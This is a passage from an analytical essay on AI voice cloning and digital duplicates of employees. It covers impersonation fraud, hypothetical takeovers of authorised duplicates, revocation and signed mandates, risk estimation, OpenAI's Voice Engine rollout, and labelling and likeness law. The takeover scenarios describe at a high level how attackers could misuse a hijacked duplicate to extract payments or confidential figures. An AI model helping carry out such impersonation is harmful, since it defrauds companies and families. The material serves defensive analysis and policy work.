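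A language model to write the words is even easier to find. The best open-weight language models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters for difficult research but hardly at all for a short call about an urgent invoice.

### Whether closing one service reduces misuse

If the authorities closed a voice-cloning service that thieves favour, some thieves would give up and others would switch. Let *d* be the share of the fraud, by value, whose perpetrators switch to another tool, and *s* their success with it compared with the old one. Closing the service then prevents a share of the harm equal to

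1 − *d* × *s*.

If a voice-cloning service closes and 90% of the fraudsters who used it switch to another, where they are 90% as successful as before, the closure prevents 19% of the harm. If 50% switch and are 80% as successful, it prevents 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for voice cloning.

The effect of one company's checks probably depends on what other services do. Consumer Reports found that four of six companies asked for no real proof of consent, so a thief whom one company turned away could go to another. If all hosted services had strong checks, he would have to install an open model. An organised gang would manage that easily, while someone acting on impulse might not bother, although apps like Voicebox make it easier each year.

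Closing a hosted service also deprives investigators of evidence. The company that runs it can tell the police which account made a recording and who paid for it, but a thief's laptop sends no such records to anyone. Banning dishonest customers and requiring similar checks from every hosted service would preserve more evidence than shutting one company down.

### Taking over an authorised duplicate

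TrendAI's report is mostly about takeovers of authorised duplicates. TrendAI acknowledges that no takeover of an employee's duplicate has been publicly documented, so the report's examples are hypothetical. The company also sells products meant to prevent such takeovers.

In one scenario, an attacker gets into the duplicate of a chief financial officer and asks how large an unplanned purchase the company could make without the board's approval. A block on payments doesn't help because no money moves, but the attacker now knows how much to ask for. The vendor should therefore restrict which questions the duplicate answers, and for whom, as well as what it can do.

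TrendAI is only partly right that a takeover is worse than a stolen password because a company can reset a password but not an identity. If a thief steals the finance director's login, the firm can change it and end the session, which leaves the thief without a duplicate. The firm can't give the director a new voice or recover emails and answers the thief has already copied. This copying causes the permanent damage, but it takes time and may leave traces, so a firm that notices the theft within an hour can prevent much of it.

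TrendAI also predicts that the compromise of employees' duplicates will surpass credential theft by the end of 2027. This prediction deserves little weight because there are no known cases so far. The two categories also overlap, since stealing credentials is the first item on TrendAI's list of ways to hijack a duplicate.

A more ordinary danger is that nobody switches the duplicate off when the employee leaves. The company may forget it, keep it to answer questions about old projects, or restore it from a backup. TrendAI imagines a departed finance chief whose duplicate persuades a colleague to approve an "emergency" payment of $500,000. The duplicate would have to model who trusts whom in the company, an ability that TrendAI itself calls largely experimental. But a thief who found a forgotten duplicate could do the persuading himself, and the former employee would be unlikely to notice.

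The simplest remedy is to connect the duplicate to the personnel system, so that it stops on the employee's last day. TrendAI also suggests an alarm that sounds if the duplicate is active within five minutes of the employee using a door badge somewhere else. That would be a poor rule for a duplicate meant to attend meetings in a director's absence. It would work better as a check on who is instructing the duplicate. If the director's badge opens a door in London while someone in another city gives her duplicate orders, the firm should call her.

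### What it takes to revoke a duplicate

Switching off one program does not contain a duplicate if other copies still have access. The firm needs to make the duplicate's digital keys expire, perhaps after an hour, and renew them only while the director remains employed and consents. A copy restored from last year's backup then has only expired keys.

The firm should also sign everything the duplicate sends, using a key kept on a separate server. A thief who copies the duplicate can then imitate the director's style but can't produce the signature. The firm also needs a register of live duplicates, so that recipients can check whether a signature is still valid. The register should list whom each duplicate represents, who is responsible for it and what it may do. The firm could then change a duplicate's entry, and every recipient who checks the register would know to reject its messages. TrendAI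 advises companies that already use duplicates to find out which ones exist and who has access to them.

Finally, the firm has to delete the recordings, documents, speaker embedding and backups, including any held by its suppliers. If it fine-tuned a model on the emails, it has to delete the model too, because training changed the model's parameters. The log of past instructions also contains personal information, but deleting it could destroy the evidence of a fraud or a bribe. The firm could instead store the log separately for a fixed period.

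| Measure | Outsider's own copy | Thief using a stolen login | Duplicate still running after she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the password | No effect | Locks him out | No effect |
| Expiring keys | No effect | Little effect until the firm stops renewing them | Stops it once the firm records her departure |
| Signatures and a register | Recipients who check will reject it | No effect until someone reports the theft | Recipients who check will reject it once the firm updates the register |
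| Deleting data and copies | No effect | Doesn't reach what he has already copied | Stops it, if the firm finds every copy |

These measures also determine what withdrawing consent can achieve. The director can require an honest firm to stop using her duplicate and delete it, and anyone who continues to use it no longer has her permission. But withdrawing consent doesn't remove a copy that neither she nor the firm knows about, and it can't undo a payment a colleague has already made.

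Outsiders could never use Dennett's duplicate, and the team deleted it after his death, so it was about as easy to contain as any duplicate could be. But his books and articles are still in print, and anyone could make another from them.

Giving people more control over their duplicates can also make containment harder. Fenwick and Jurcys want the person duplicated to hold the ultimate right to transfer a duplicate as well as delete it. If the director could take her duplicate to her next job, her old employer's budgets might go with it. A fair compromise would let her take her voice and her own writing while the company keeps or deletes everything confidential.

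### Proving whom an agent represents

Personal AI agents already send email and buy things through accounts that their users connect. Even if an agent doesn't imitate its user, whoever receives its order has to work out whether the user authorised it, just as a colleague of the finance director has to with a request made in her name. An email address is weak evidence of authorisation, since a thief may control the mailbox.

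A better system would let the agent prove its authority. The construction company could sign a short digital mandate stating that a particular agent acts for the finance director, may order supplies worth up to $500, and may do so until the end of the month. The agent would attach the mandate to each order and sign the order with its own key. The supplier's software would then check four things:

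1. The company's signature on the mandate is genuine.
2. The agent named in the mandate signed this order.
3. The mandate covers this kind of purchase and this amount.
4. The mandate has not expired, and the company has not cancelled it.

Each order also needs a date, a named recipient and a unique number, or a thief could resend an old order. If the agent orders $400 of safety helmets, the supplier can accept without calling anyone. If it asks for a refund to a new bank account, which the mandate doesn't cover, the supplier should call the director.

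An outsider's copy would fail the first or second check. A thief who has taken over the agent would pass all four until somebody cancelled the mandate, but he could spend only within its limits. The mandate shows whom the agent represents but doesn't establish that this party is honest. A fraudster can set up his own company and issue valid mandates in its name, so the supplier also needs a trustworthy way to learn which signature belongs to the construction company.

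A signed mandate would do less against bribery. If a director's agent emails a procurement officer about a consultancy, the signature makes it hard for the director to deny that the message came from her agent, but she can still say that she never asked for it. The city's software would reject the message only if the mandate excluded contact with public officials during a tender.

Families would be the last to benefit from mandates. A missing mandate is a warning only where genuine requests normally carry one, as they could between a company and its regular suppliers. A grandmother's real grandson calls her without one, so she can't use its absence to judge whether a voice asking for bail money is his.

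## Can the risk be judged before release?

A developer that may be unable to recall a duplicate has good reason to judge the danger before selling it. It can fairly easily list the ways people might misuse the product, but its estimate of the harm each would cause will be very uncertain.

### Listing the possible misuses

The firm that sells the finance director's duplicate could begin by listing the people who might misuse it. For each, it would note whom they would deceive, through which channel and for what gain, and which safeguard is meant to stop them.

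| Who | Whom they deceive | Channel | Gain | Safeguard in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen login | Accounts clerk | Call or email from the authorised duplicate | A payment | Director confirms payment requests on her own phone |
| Outsider who trains a copy on the duplicate's answers | Supplier or bank | Call from the copy | A payment or confidential figures | Only colleagues can talk to the duplicate |
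| Employee who can edit the duplicate's files | Anyone who asks it for bank details | Forged note in the files | Payments sent to a new account | Log of every change to the files |
| The director | Investigators, afterwards | Call to a procurement officer | A city contract | Log of instructions, and a block on contacting officials |
| Her former employer | Customers and colleagues | Duplicate still running after she leaves | Use of her authority | Shutdown linked to the personnel system |

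The director's row is unusual because the procurement officer may know exactly what is going on. The firm should therefore also ask who would lose out, in this case the city and the honest bidders.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a similar method for cyberattacks, combining kinds of attacker, target and attack. Their example produces 560 combinations, far too many to study, so they keep the ones that have happened before or seem plausible and add a few new ones. The new ones matter a great deal for duplicates. TrendAI knew of no publicly documented takeover of an employee's duplicate, so a firm that relied only on past cases would delete that risk, which is the first row of its table.

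### Estimating the yearly loss

For each row, the firm can estimate the yearly loss as

*N* × *m* × *a* × *s* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of users, *m* the share of them who misuse the product (or whose accounts a thief misuses), *a* the number of attempts per misuser, *s* the share of attempts that succeed and *L* the average loss per success. Murray and colleagues use almost the same formula. The firm then subtracts the loss that would have happened anyway, which leaves the added risk.

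The table applies this to the thief with a stolen login, using invented figures. Without a duplicate, he would still have access to the director's mailbox and could write to the clerk himself.

| Factor (illustrative) | With the duplicate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share whose account a thief takes over | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts per thief | 4 | 4 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 5% | 3% |
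| Loss per success | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| **Yearly loss** | **$2.5 million** | **$1.2 million** |

The duplicate adds $1.3 million a year, or $130 per customer. It would be unfair to blame the duplicate for the whole $2.5 million, or to dismiss the increase because thieves can already send emails.

A single success rate may also be misleading. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models AI-assisted cyberattacks, uses a separate success rate for the attempts that AI makes possible. These attempts can succeed less often than those of experienced criminals, because AI attracts less-skilled attackers to difficult targets, where most of them fail.

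Developers and researchers often fail to compare a product's risks with those that would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reviews a 2019 paper on voice cloning and finds that it clearly identified the threat of scams. But the 2019 paper hardly compared open models with closed ones or with other tools that could be misused in the same way, and it didn't analyse how well existing defences worked.

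The answer also depends on which other products are on sale. Fortune (2024) reported that several startups already sold similar technology when OpenAI announced its voice cloner, Voice Engine, in March 2024. OpenAI could have argued that releasing Voice Engine would add little fraud, because thieves already had other tools.

This argument is sound for one company but troubling when every company uses it. Suppose ten services are equally good at cloning voices. Each can truthfully say that any thieves it turned away would go to the other nine. If all ten reason this way, none of them adds a safeguard, even though safeguards at all ten would keep thieves from using any of these services. A developer should therefore also estimate how much fraud would remain if its competitors took the same precaution.

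### Risk matrices

A firm that doesn't trust its own estimates of probability and loss could use a risk matrix, as Danaher and Nyholm suggest. This one has three bands for probability, divided at 1% and 10%, and three for loss, divided at $10,000 and $1 million, with a rating for each combination.

| Yearly probability | Loss under $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
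| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose one kind of misuse has an 11% chance of costing $11,000, and another has a 9% chance of costing $990,000. The matrix rates the first high and the second medium. But the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $1,210 for the first and $89,100 for the second, about 74 times as much. A firm that dealt with its "high" risks first would start with the one that has the smaller expected loss.

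Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such reversals are possible and found several other faults. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They also give the same rating to very different risks. The middle cell of the matrix above covers expected losses from $100 to $100,000.

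Risk matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, as is probably true of fraud. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless". Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a risk with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 as medium because one value is high, although their product is only 0.035. It rates a risk with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 as low because neither value is high, although their product is 0.14, four times as large.

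Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The standard's matrix rates the second leak as the higher risk, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. A voice-cloning service could make the same mistake by focusing on one huge theft like Arup's and ignoring thousands of small thefts from families.

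Krisper wants engineers to replace risk matrices with estimated numerical ranges. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, are less critical of matrices. They rated 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix rated a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections. They acknowledge that the real data included few serious risks, which limited the test. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

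A matrix may be good enough for a first sort of the misuse table. But a firm that knows enough to choose a band can usually multiply two rough numbers instead, which takes no longer and avoids the reversal.

### How the uncertainty grows

The firm knows how many customers it has but must guess the other four factors in the formula. Suppose it can estimate each to within a factor of 3 either way. For example, if its best guess is that 5% of attempts succeed, the true figure probably lies between 1.7% and 15%. Suppose also that the four errors are independent and that each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve.

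Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. When independent quantities with equal spreads are added together, the spread of the total grows with the square root of their number. Four factors therefore double it:

√4 × log 3 = 2 × log 3 = log 9.

The firm's estimate of $2.5 million is the product of four numbers and is accurate only to within a factor of 9, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $280,000 to $22.5 million. The range would be wider if the errors in the four numbers tended to be in the same direction. If they always were, the factor would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

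Subtracting a second uncertain estimate, for the world without the duplicate, could add to the uncertainty. The firm can partly avoid this by estimating what share of the thefts would have happened anyway, so that it only has to guess the number of stolen logins once.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one kind, they asked both human experts and language models to estimate how much AI would add to the expected loss. The human estimates were much higher, in places more than ten times as high. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

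The risk is hard to judge partly because attackers reveal little and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Better records would only partly help because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to be a sufficient guide to future harm.

A rough estimate can still be enough to make some decisions. A safeguard that halves the share of attempts that succeed also halves the loss, whatever the other factors are. Even at the bottom of the firm's range, that would prevent $140,000 in losses a year. If the safeguard costs $100,000, it passes Learned Hand's test, as long as few of the thieves it stops get the money another way.

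### What the formula leaves out

Criminals adapt, but the formula treats their behaviour as fixed. If the firm blocks payment requests, a thief may use the duplicate to ask for confidential figures instead, so a measured success rate may be wrong a few months later. The number of attempts could change even more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that with fully autonomous attacks, one person could make orders of magnitude more attempts than a human working alone. The number of attacks would then depend on what AI can do, so a developer that estimated it by counting likely criminals would miss most of the attacks.

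Lost trust is also left out. When colleagues hesitate over the finance director's genuine requests, the company loses time, even in a year with no thefts.

The formula also counts only money, but some of the worst harm falls on people who have lost no money and never used the product. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) mentions a high school athletic director who used voice cloning to fabricate racist remarks by the school's principal. The formula would put the loss at zero because nobody stole anything. It would also treat $5,000 taken from a pensioner the same as $5,000 taken from a construction company. A firm should therefore list such harms separately, even if it can't put a price on them.

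### Too early to know, too late to change

A developer who waits for better evidence may act too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is hard to control. This argument, quoted on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that control becomes difficult partly because the technology gains supporters with an interest in keeping it.

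The firm could face this problem within a few years. Once its customers have reorganised their work around duplicates that talk to suppliers, they will resist a rule against these calls, even if there have been many frauds.

The first half of the dilemma applies less well to voice cloning. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that OpenAI didn't need to test Voice Engine on a limited group to understand the risks, because criminals were already imitating children's voices to get money from parents. This is largely right about the kind of harm, but a developer can know that a fraud is possible without knowing how common it will be or how often a particular safeguard will fail.

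One way out of the dilemma is to follow the precautionary principle and act before the evidence is complete. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which applies the principle to the environment, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A developer that followed this principle would introduce strict consent checks without waiting for anyone to measure how much fraud they prevent.

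Critics complain that the principle mainly stops progress or, in words quoted by the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, that it leads "in no direction at all". The second complaint, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed, is more serious. Withholding a technology also carries risks, so a principle that forbade every risky choice would forbid both releasing it and withholding it. For example, doctors testing Voice Engine used the sound from a school video to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech. Withholding the tool might protect some people from fraud, but it would leave others like her without their own voice.

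The Rio wording partly avoids this objection, because it applies only to serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. It supports much more caution about publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo, than about offering a hosted service, which the company can still change. Collingridge similarly advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to correct if they prove mistaken.

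### How OpenAI released Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes its cautious rollout. OpenAI developed the model in late 2022 and tested it internally. In September 2023 it used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November it let developers use six preset voices, all based on recordings by professional actors. It let a small group of partners create custom voices only after these steps.

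In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced that the company would preview its synthetic-voice model but not release it widely. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It said that any broad release should include a check that the speaker has consented and a list of prominent voices to block.

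OpenAI applied similar caution to GPT-4o, a later model that could produce speech directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, names fraud through impersonation as a danger and says the company allowed only preset voices. In rare cases during testing, the model had imitated the user's voice without being asked, so OpenAI added software to end the conversation if this happened. It judged the remaining risk "minimal". That judgment is plausible for a product that offers only preset voices, but it reveals little about the risk of a product made for cloning.

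More than a year after the preview, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine, according to BGR. OpenAI has since widened access to custom voices. According to its developer guide as of October 2026, any customer of its developer service can create a voice from a written description, but only eligible customers can clone one from a recording, and each organisation can clone at most 20. OpenAI also requires a second recording in which the speaker reads a consent statement, and the voices in the two recordings must match.

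OpenAI publishes the exact wording of the consent statement, so a thief could clone the finance director's voice with another tool and have the clone read it. But he would first have to become an eligible customer, and he would have little reason to do so because he would already have a convincing clone.

It is hard to say how much fraud OpenAI's caution prevented. Other companies now sell voice cloning, including Google, whose feature is described in *Voice replication*, and xAI, which offers its cloning interface to enterprise customers. OpenAI's two posts from 2024 give neither an estimate of the expected fraud nor the level of misuse at which the company would widen or end the release. OpenAI's caution seems sensible, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it.

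### Whether frontier safety frameworks track fraud

Leading AI companies set thresholds in advance in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each company names dangerous capabilities and commits to precautions if a model reaches them. Murray and colleagues criticise the frameworks for basing thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the harm it is expected to cause. American aviation rules do set thresholds based on expected harm. They require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

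Impersonation fraud is mostly outside these frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It was meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas all the online crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost less than $21 billion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation might include using a duplicate to mislead ministers, but probably not using one to steal from a construction company.

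Reserving such frameworks for catastrophes is reasonable, but it leaves companies to deal with fraud through their terms of use and product reviews like the *GPT-4o System Card*, which seldom state how much fraud would be too much.

### Releasing in stages

A firm that can't estimate the risk well can release the duplicate in stages and learn from each one. The finance director's firm might start with 50 customers whose duplicates join only internal calls. It could then let 500 customers use their duplicates with known suppliers, before selling to anyone who wants one.

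Before the first stage, the company should write down what would make it continue, wait or stop, because once it has revenue and loyal customers, it will be tempted to explain away bad results. The limits below are illustrative.

| Sign | Move to the next stage | Stay at this stage | Switch off outside calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test attacks that get a payment request past the safeguards | Under 2% | 2% to 10% | Over 10% |
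| Time from report of a stolen login to shutdown | Under 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Over 4 hours |
| Real thefts through a duplicate | None | One, and the firm has fixed the cause | Two, or one with an unknown cause |

Someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should apply these rules, and the contracts should let the firm suspend a feature without paying compensation. Otherwise the last column will be hard to enforce.

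A small trial without thefts is very little evidence that a duplicate is safe. If thieves succeed against 1 in 1,000 customers each year, as in the example above, a year-long trial with 50 customers has a 95% chance of having no thefts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 customers to go a year without a theft. This is why two of the three signs in the table don't depend on real thefts. The firm can hire people to attack the duplicate hundreds of times in a week.

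A trial can also understate the risk because of how its customers are chosen. OpenAI tested Voice Engine with trusted partners who had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent. Such a trial can show whether the watermark works and how honest people use the product, but not what share of the public would misuse it.

A firm may have to go back a stage when it gives the duplicate a new task. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook, calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and notes that even a bridge can become more experimental if engineers use new materials. Similarly, a duplicate that has joined budget calls for two years without trouble becomes more experimental when it starts negotiating with suppliers, because the firm has little experience of using it for that task.

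A stopping rule works only while the developer can still withdraw the model. Microsoft, for example, could not recall the copies of VibeVoice that people had downloaded. A developer should therefore complete its trials on a hosted version before publishing a model's weights.

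## What the law requires and whether it is enforced

Few laws dealt with voice cloning in early 2024, so OpenAI could largely decide for itself how cautiously to release Voice Engine. Lawmakers have since written rules on labelling synthetic content and on copying a person's voice or face without consent. Much older laws punish fraud, whatever tool is used to commit it.

### Labelling

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules left it almost unchanged, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Providers must ensure that people are told when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect.

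The deployer has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes doesn't count as a deployer, and creators of satire or art can disclose less prominently.

Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to another law firm, Cobalt, so this duty has applied to most existing voice cloners for only a few days. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For small companies, it is whichever is lower. A voluntary code of practice, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), sets out practical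 steps for complying. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that the code will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

Under Article 50, the firm that sells the finance director's duplicate must make it identify itself and mark its speech. The construction company must tell suppliers that the face and voice are artificial. An outsider who copies the director will ignore the duty to disclose. If he uses a commercial service sold in Europe, its developer must mark the voice. The marking duty also applies to free and open-source systems, which the Act otherwise largely exempts. But the clerk's phone does not check for the mark, so Article 50 provides only half of Dennett's plan. It requires marking but not detection.

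China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to more of the companies and people involved. A service that generates synthetic content must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a spoken notice or distinctive sound in audio, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and warn viewers about content that is or may be synthetic. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A customer can ask for content without the visible or audible label, but the service must then explain that the customer has a duty to add one. It must also keep a record of who received the content, and hold that record for at least six months. The record could help the police more than the label does, since a thief would cut the spoken notice. The rules contain no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in other Chinese laws.

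The United States has no general federal labelling law. California's AI Transparency Act, which takes effect on 2 August 2026, requires developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool that detects them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the system's ability to add the marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but there is no licence to revoke if someone stole the system.

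### Consent and likeness

Denmark's government wants to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without their consent. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The planned start date has slipped twice. A draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) gave 31 March 2026, and a later one gave 1 July.

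The drafts protect everyone, including foreign nationals. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), protection would last for 50 years after death and be enforced through the EU's Digital Services Act. A person could report an imitation as illegal content, and regulators can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaching that act. The bill targets sharing, so it would not apply to a company that only supplies the cloning tool.

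Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, applies to some toolmakers. It forbids making a person's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. It also makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The person copied can sue for damages and a court order, and a breach is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of just under a year in jail. An app built to imitate named singers would be an obvious target. A company that offers a general cloning service can argue that the tool's main purpose is lawful, even if the company knows that some customers use it to steal.

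The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that every individual could control the use of their voice and visual likeness in digital replicas, and that individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas. Penalties could reach $750,000, and a person could license a replica for at most ten years at a time, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*.

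The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Marsha Blackburn is one of the bill's two lead sponsors. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill of hers that would let people sue over deepfakes. The article's description of the blocked bill fits the NO FAKES Act.

Senator Marsha Blackburn presented the bill partly as a measure against scammers in her office's statement, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), but it might do little to stop them. The 2025 version mainly covered replicas made available to the public and tools designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas. If the current version has the same limits, a thief who uses a replica to ring one clerk probably wouldn't breach it.

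China proposed rules on "digital humans" in April 2026. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) explains that these are virtual figures that simulate human appearance and behaviour, and the regulator presents the draft as a response to risks including fraud and impersonation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, a service would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model someone, and would have to delete that information when the person withdraws consent. The law platform Mondaq notes that the draft seems to cover brands and others in the advertising business as well as AI developers.

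This is close to Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition, but the regulator was still processing comments in July, and no final version seems to have appeared. The weaker rules in force since January 2023 require a service that edits faces or voices to prompt its customer to notify the person concerned and get that person's consent. The service doesn't have to check that the customer did so, so the prompt is little better than the ticked boxes Consumer Reports criticised.

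The strictest rules on using a person's likeness concern sexual images. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains. The EU's July amendments go further by banning AI systems designed to generate such images, after a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026. No comparable ban covers tools designed to imitate someone such as a finance director.

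### Impersonation and fraud

Under US federal law, stealing money with a cloned voice is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Federal identity-theft law also forbids using another person's "means of identification" in connection with a federal crime or a state felony, and the maximum sentence in serious cases is 15 years. If the crime is fraud, a separate offence can add a fixed two years to the sentence.

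The definition of a means of identification includes a "voice print", along with fingerprints and iris images. A voice print usually means a set of measurements that identifies a speaker, much like a speaker embedding. No court seems to have decided whether synthetic speech in someone's voice counts as one. This will rarely matter, because the definition also includes names. An outsider who tells the clerk he is the finance director has used her name as well as her voice.

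These laws apply to the wrongdoer and to anyone who knowingly helps. A developer that merely suspects some of its customers are thieves is not an accomplice, because aiding a crime requires intending to help bring it about.

Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has forbidden anyone to pose as a business, a government body or an officer of either. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate. The rule covers the call to the clerk, but not a call to a grandmother from someone claiming to be her grandson.

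In March 2024 the FTC proposed to close this gap by also forbidding the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed to hold suppliers liable for providing goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers will use them for illegal impersonation. That liability would have been the closest thing in American federal law to a duty on cloning services to guard against foreseeable misuse.

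The FTC dropped the part about suppliers in December 2024, at least "at this time", and listed the objections in its official notice (FTC, December 2024). Three trade associations, the Consumer Technology Association, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), raised questions about whether suppliers would have to look for misuse of their products, what this would cost, and whether the rule would discourage useful technology. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, argued that none of the reports before the FTC identified a supplier that had itself passed on a false statement.

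The FTC had said that the proposal would not change what is legal, because the FTC Act already forbids deceptive impersonation and supplying the means for it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed both this and the FTC's view that compliance would cost nothing. The FTC may be right about the law, but the proposal could still be useful, because the FTC generally can't fine a first offender under the Act alone. Its claim about costs is harder to believe, since a careful company with "reason to know" of misuse would have to spend money to find it.

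The ban on impersonating individuals was much less controversial, since Andreessen Horowitz and SIIA both supported it. The FTC scheduled a hearing on the ban for 17 January 2025, but no final rule seems to have followed.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers generally need consent before using such a voice in calls to mobile phones and homes. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the breach was wilful. The ruling covers callers but not the developers of the voices, and the law generally doesn't protect ordinary office landlines. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in a case about faxes, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law, so a judge could reject the ruling on AI voices.

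State laws on the most advanced AI models cover very little fraud. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes theft "by false pretense" only if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight, and the theft would have to be about 40 times the size of Arup's to qualify. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect in January 2027, are also aimed at large frontier developers and extreme harm, so none of the three laws would normally apply to a company that sells voice clones.

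The table shows how the three groups of rules apply to the cases of the finance director, the grandmother and a falsely accused official, assuming each rule is in force where the events happen.

| Case | Labelling | Likeness | Impersonation and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider calls the clerk in the director's cloned voice | Developer must mark the voice, but the clerk's phone doesn't check | Mostly no, because the call is private | Yes, against the outsider |
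| A caller begs a grandmother for bail money in her grandson's voice | Same as above | Same as above | Yes, against the caller, but not under the FTC's rule |
| A thief takes over the director's authorised duplicate | Duplicate already identifies itself | Mostly no, because its messages are private | Yes, against the thief |
| Someone posts a fabricated recording of an official taking a bribe | Developer must mark it, and the poster may have to disclose it | Yes, against the poster, and the platform must remove it | Only if it is part of a fraud |
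| The director has her duplicate hint at a bribe | Duplicate already identifies itself | No, because she consented | No, but bribery law applies |

Likeness laws protect the person who was duplicated most directly, but they apply clearly to only one of these five cases. Fraud laws cover more of the cases but barely apply to the developer.

### The cloned Biden calls

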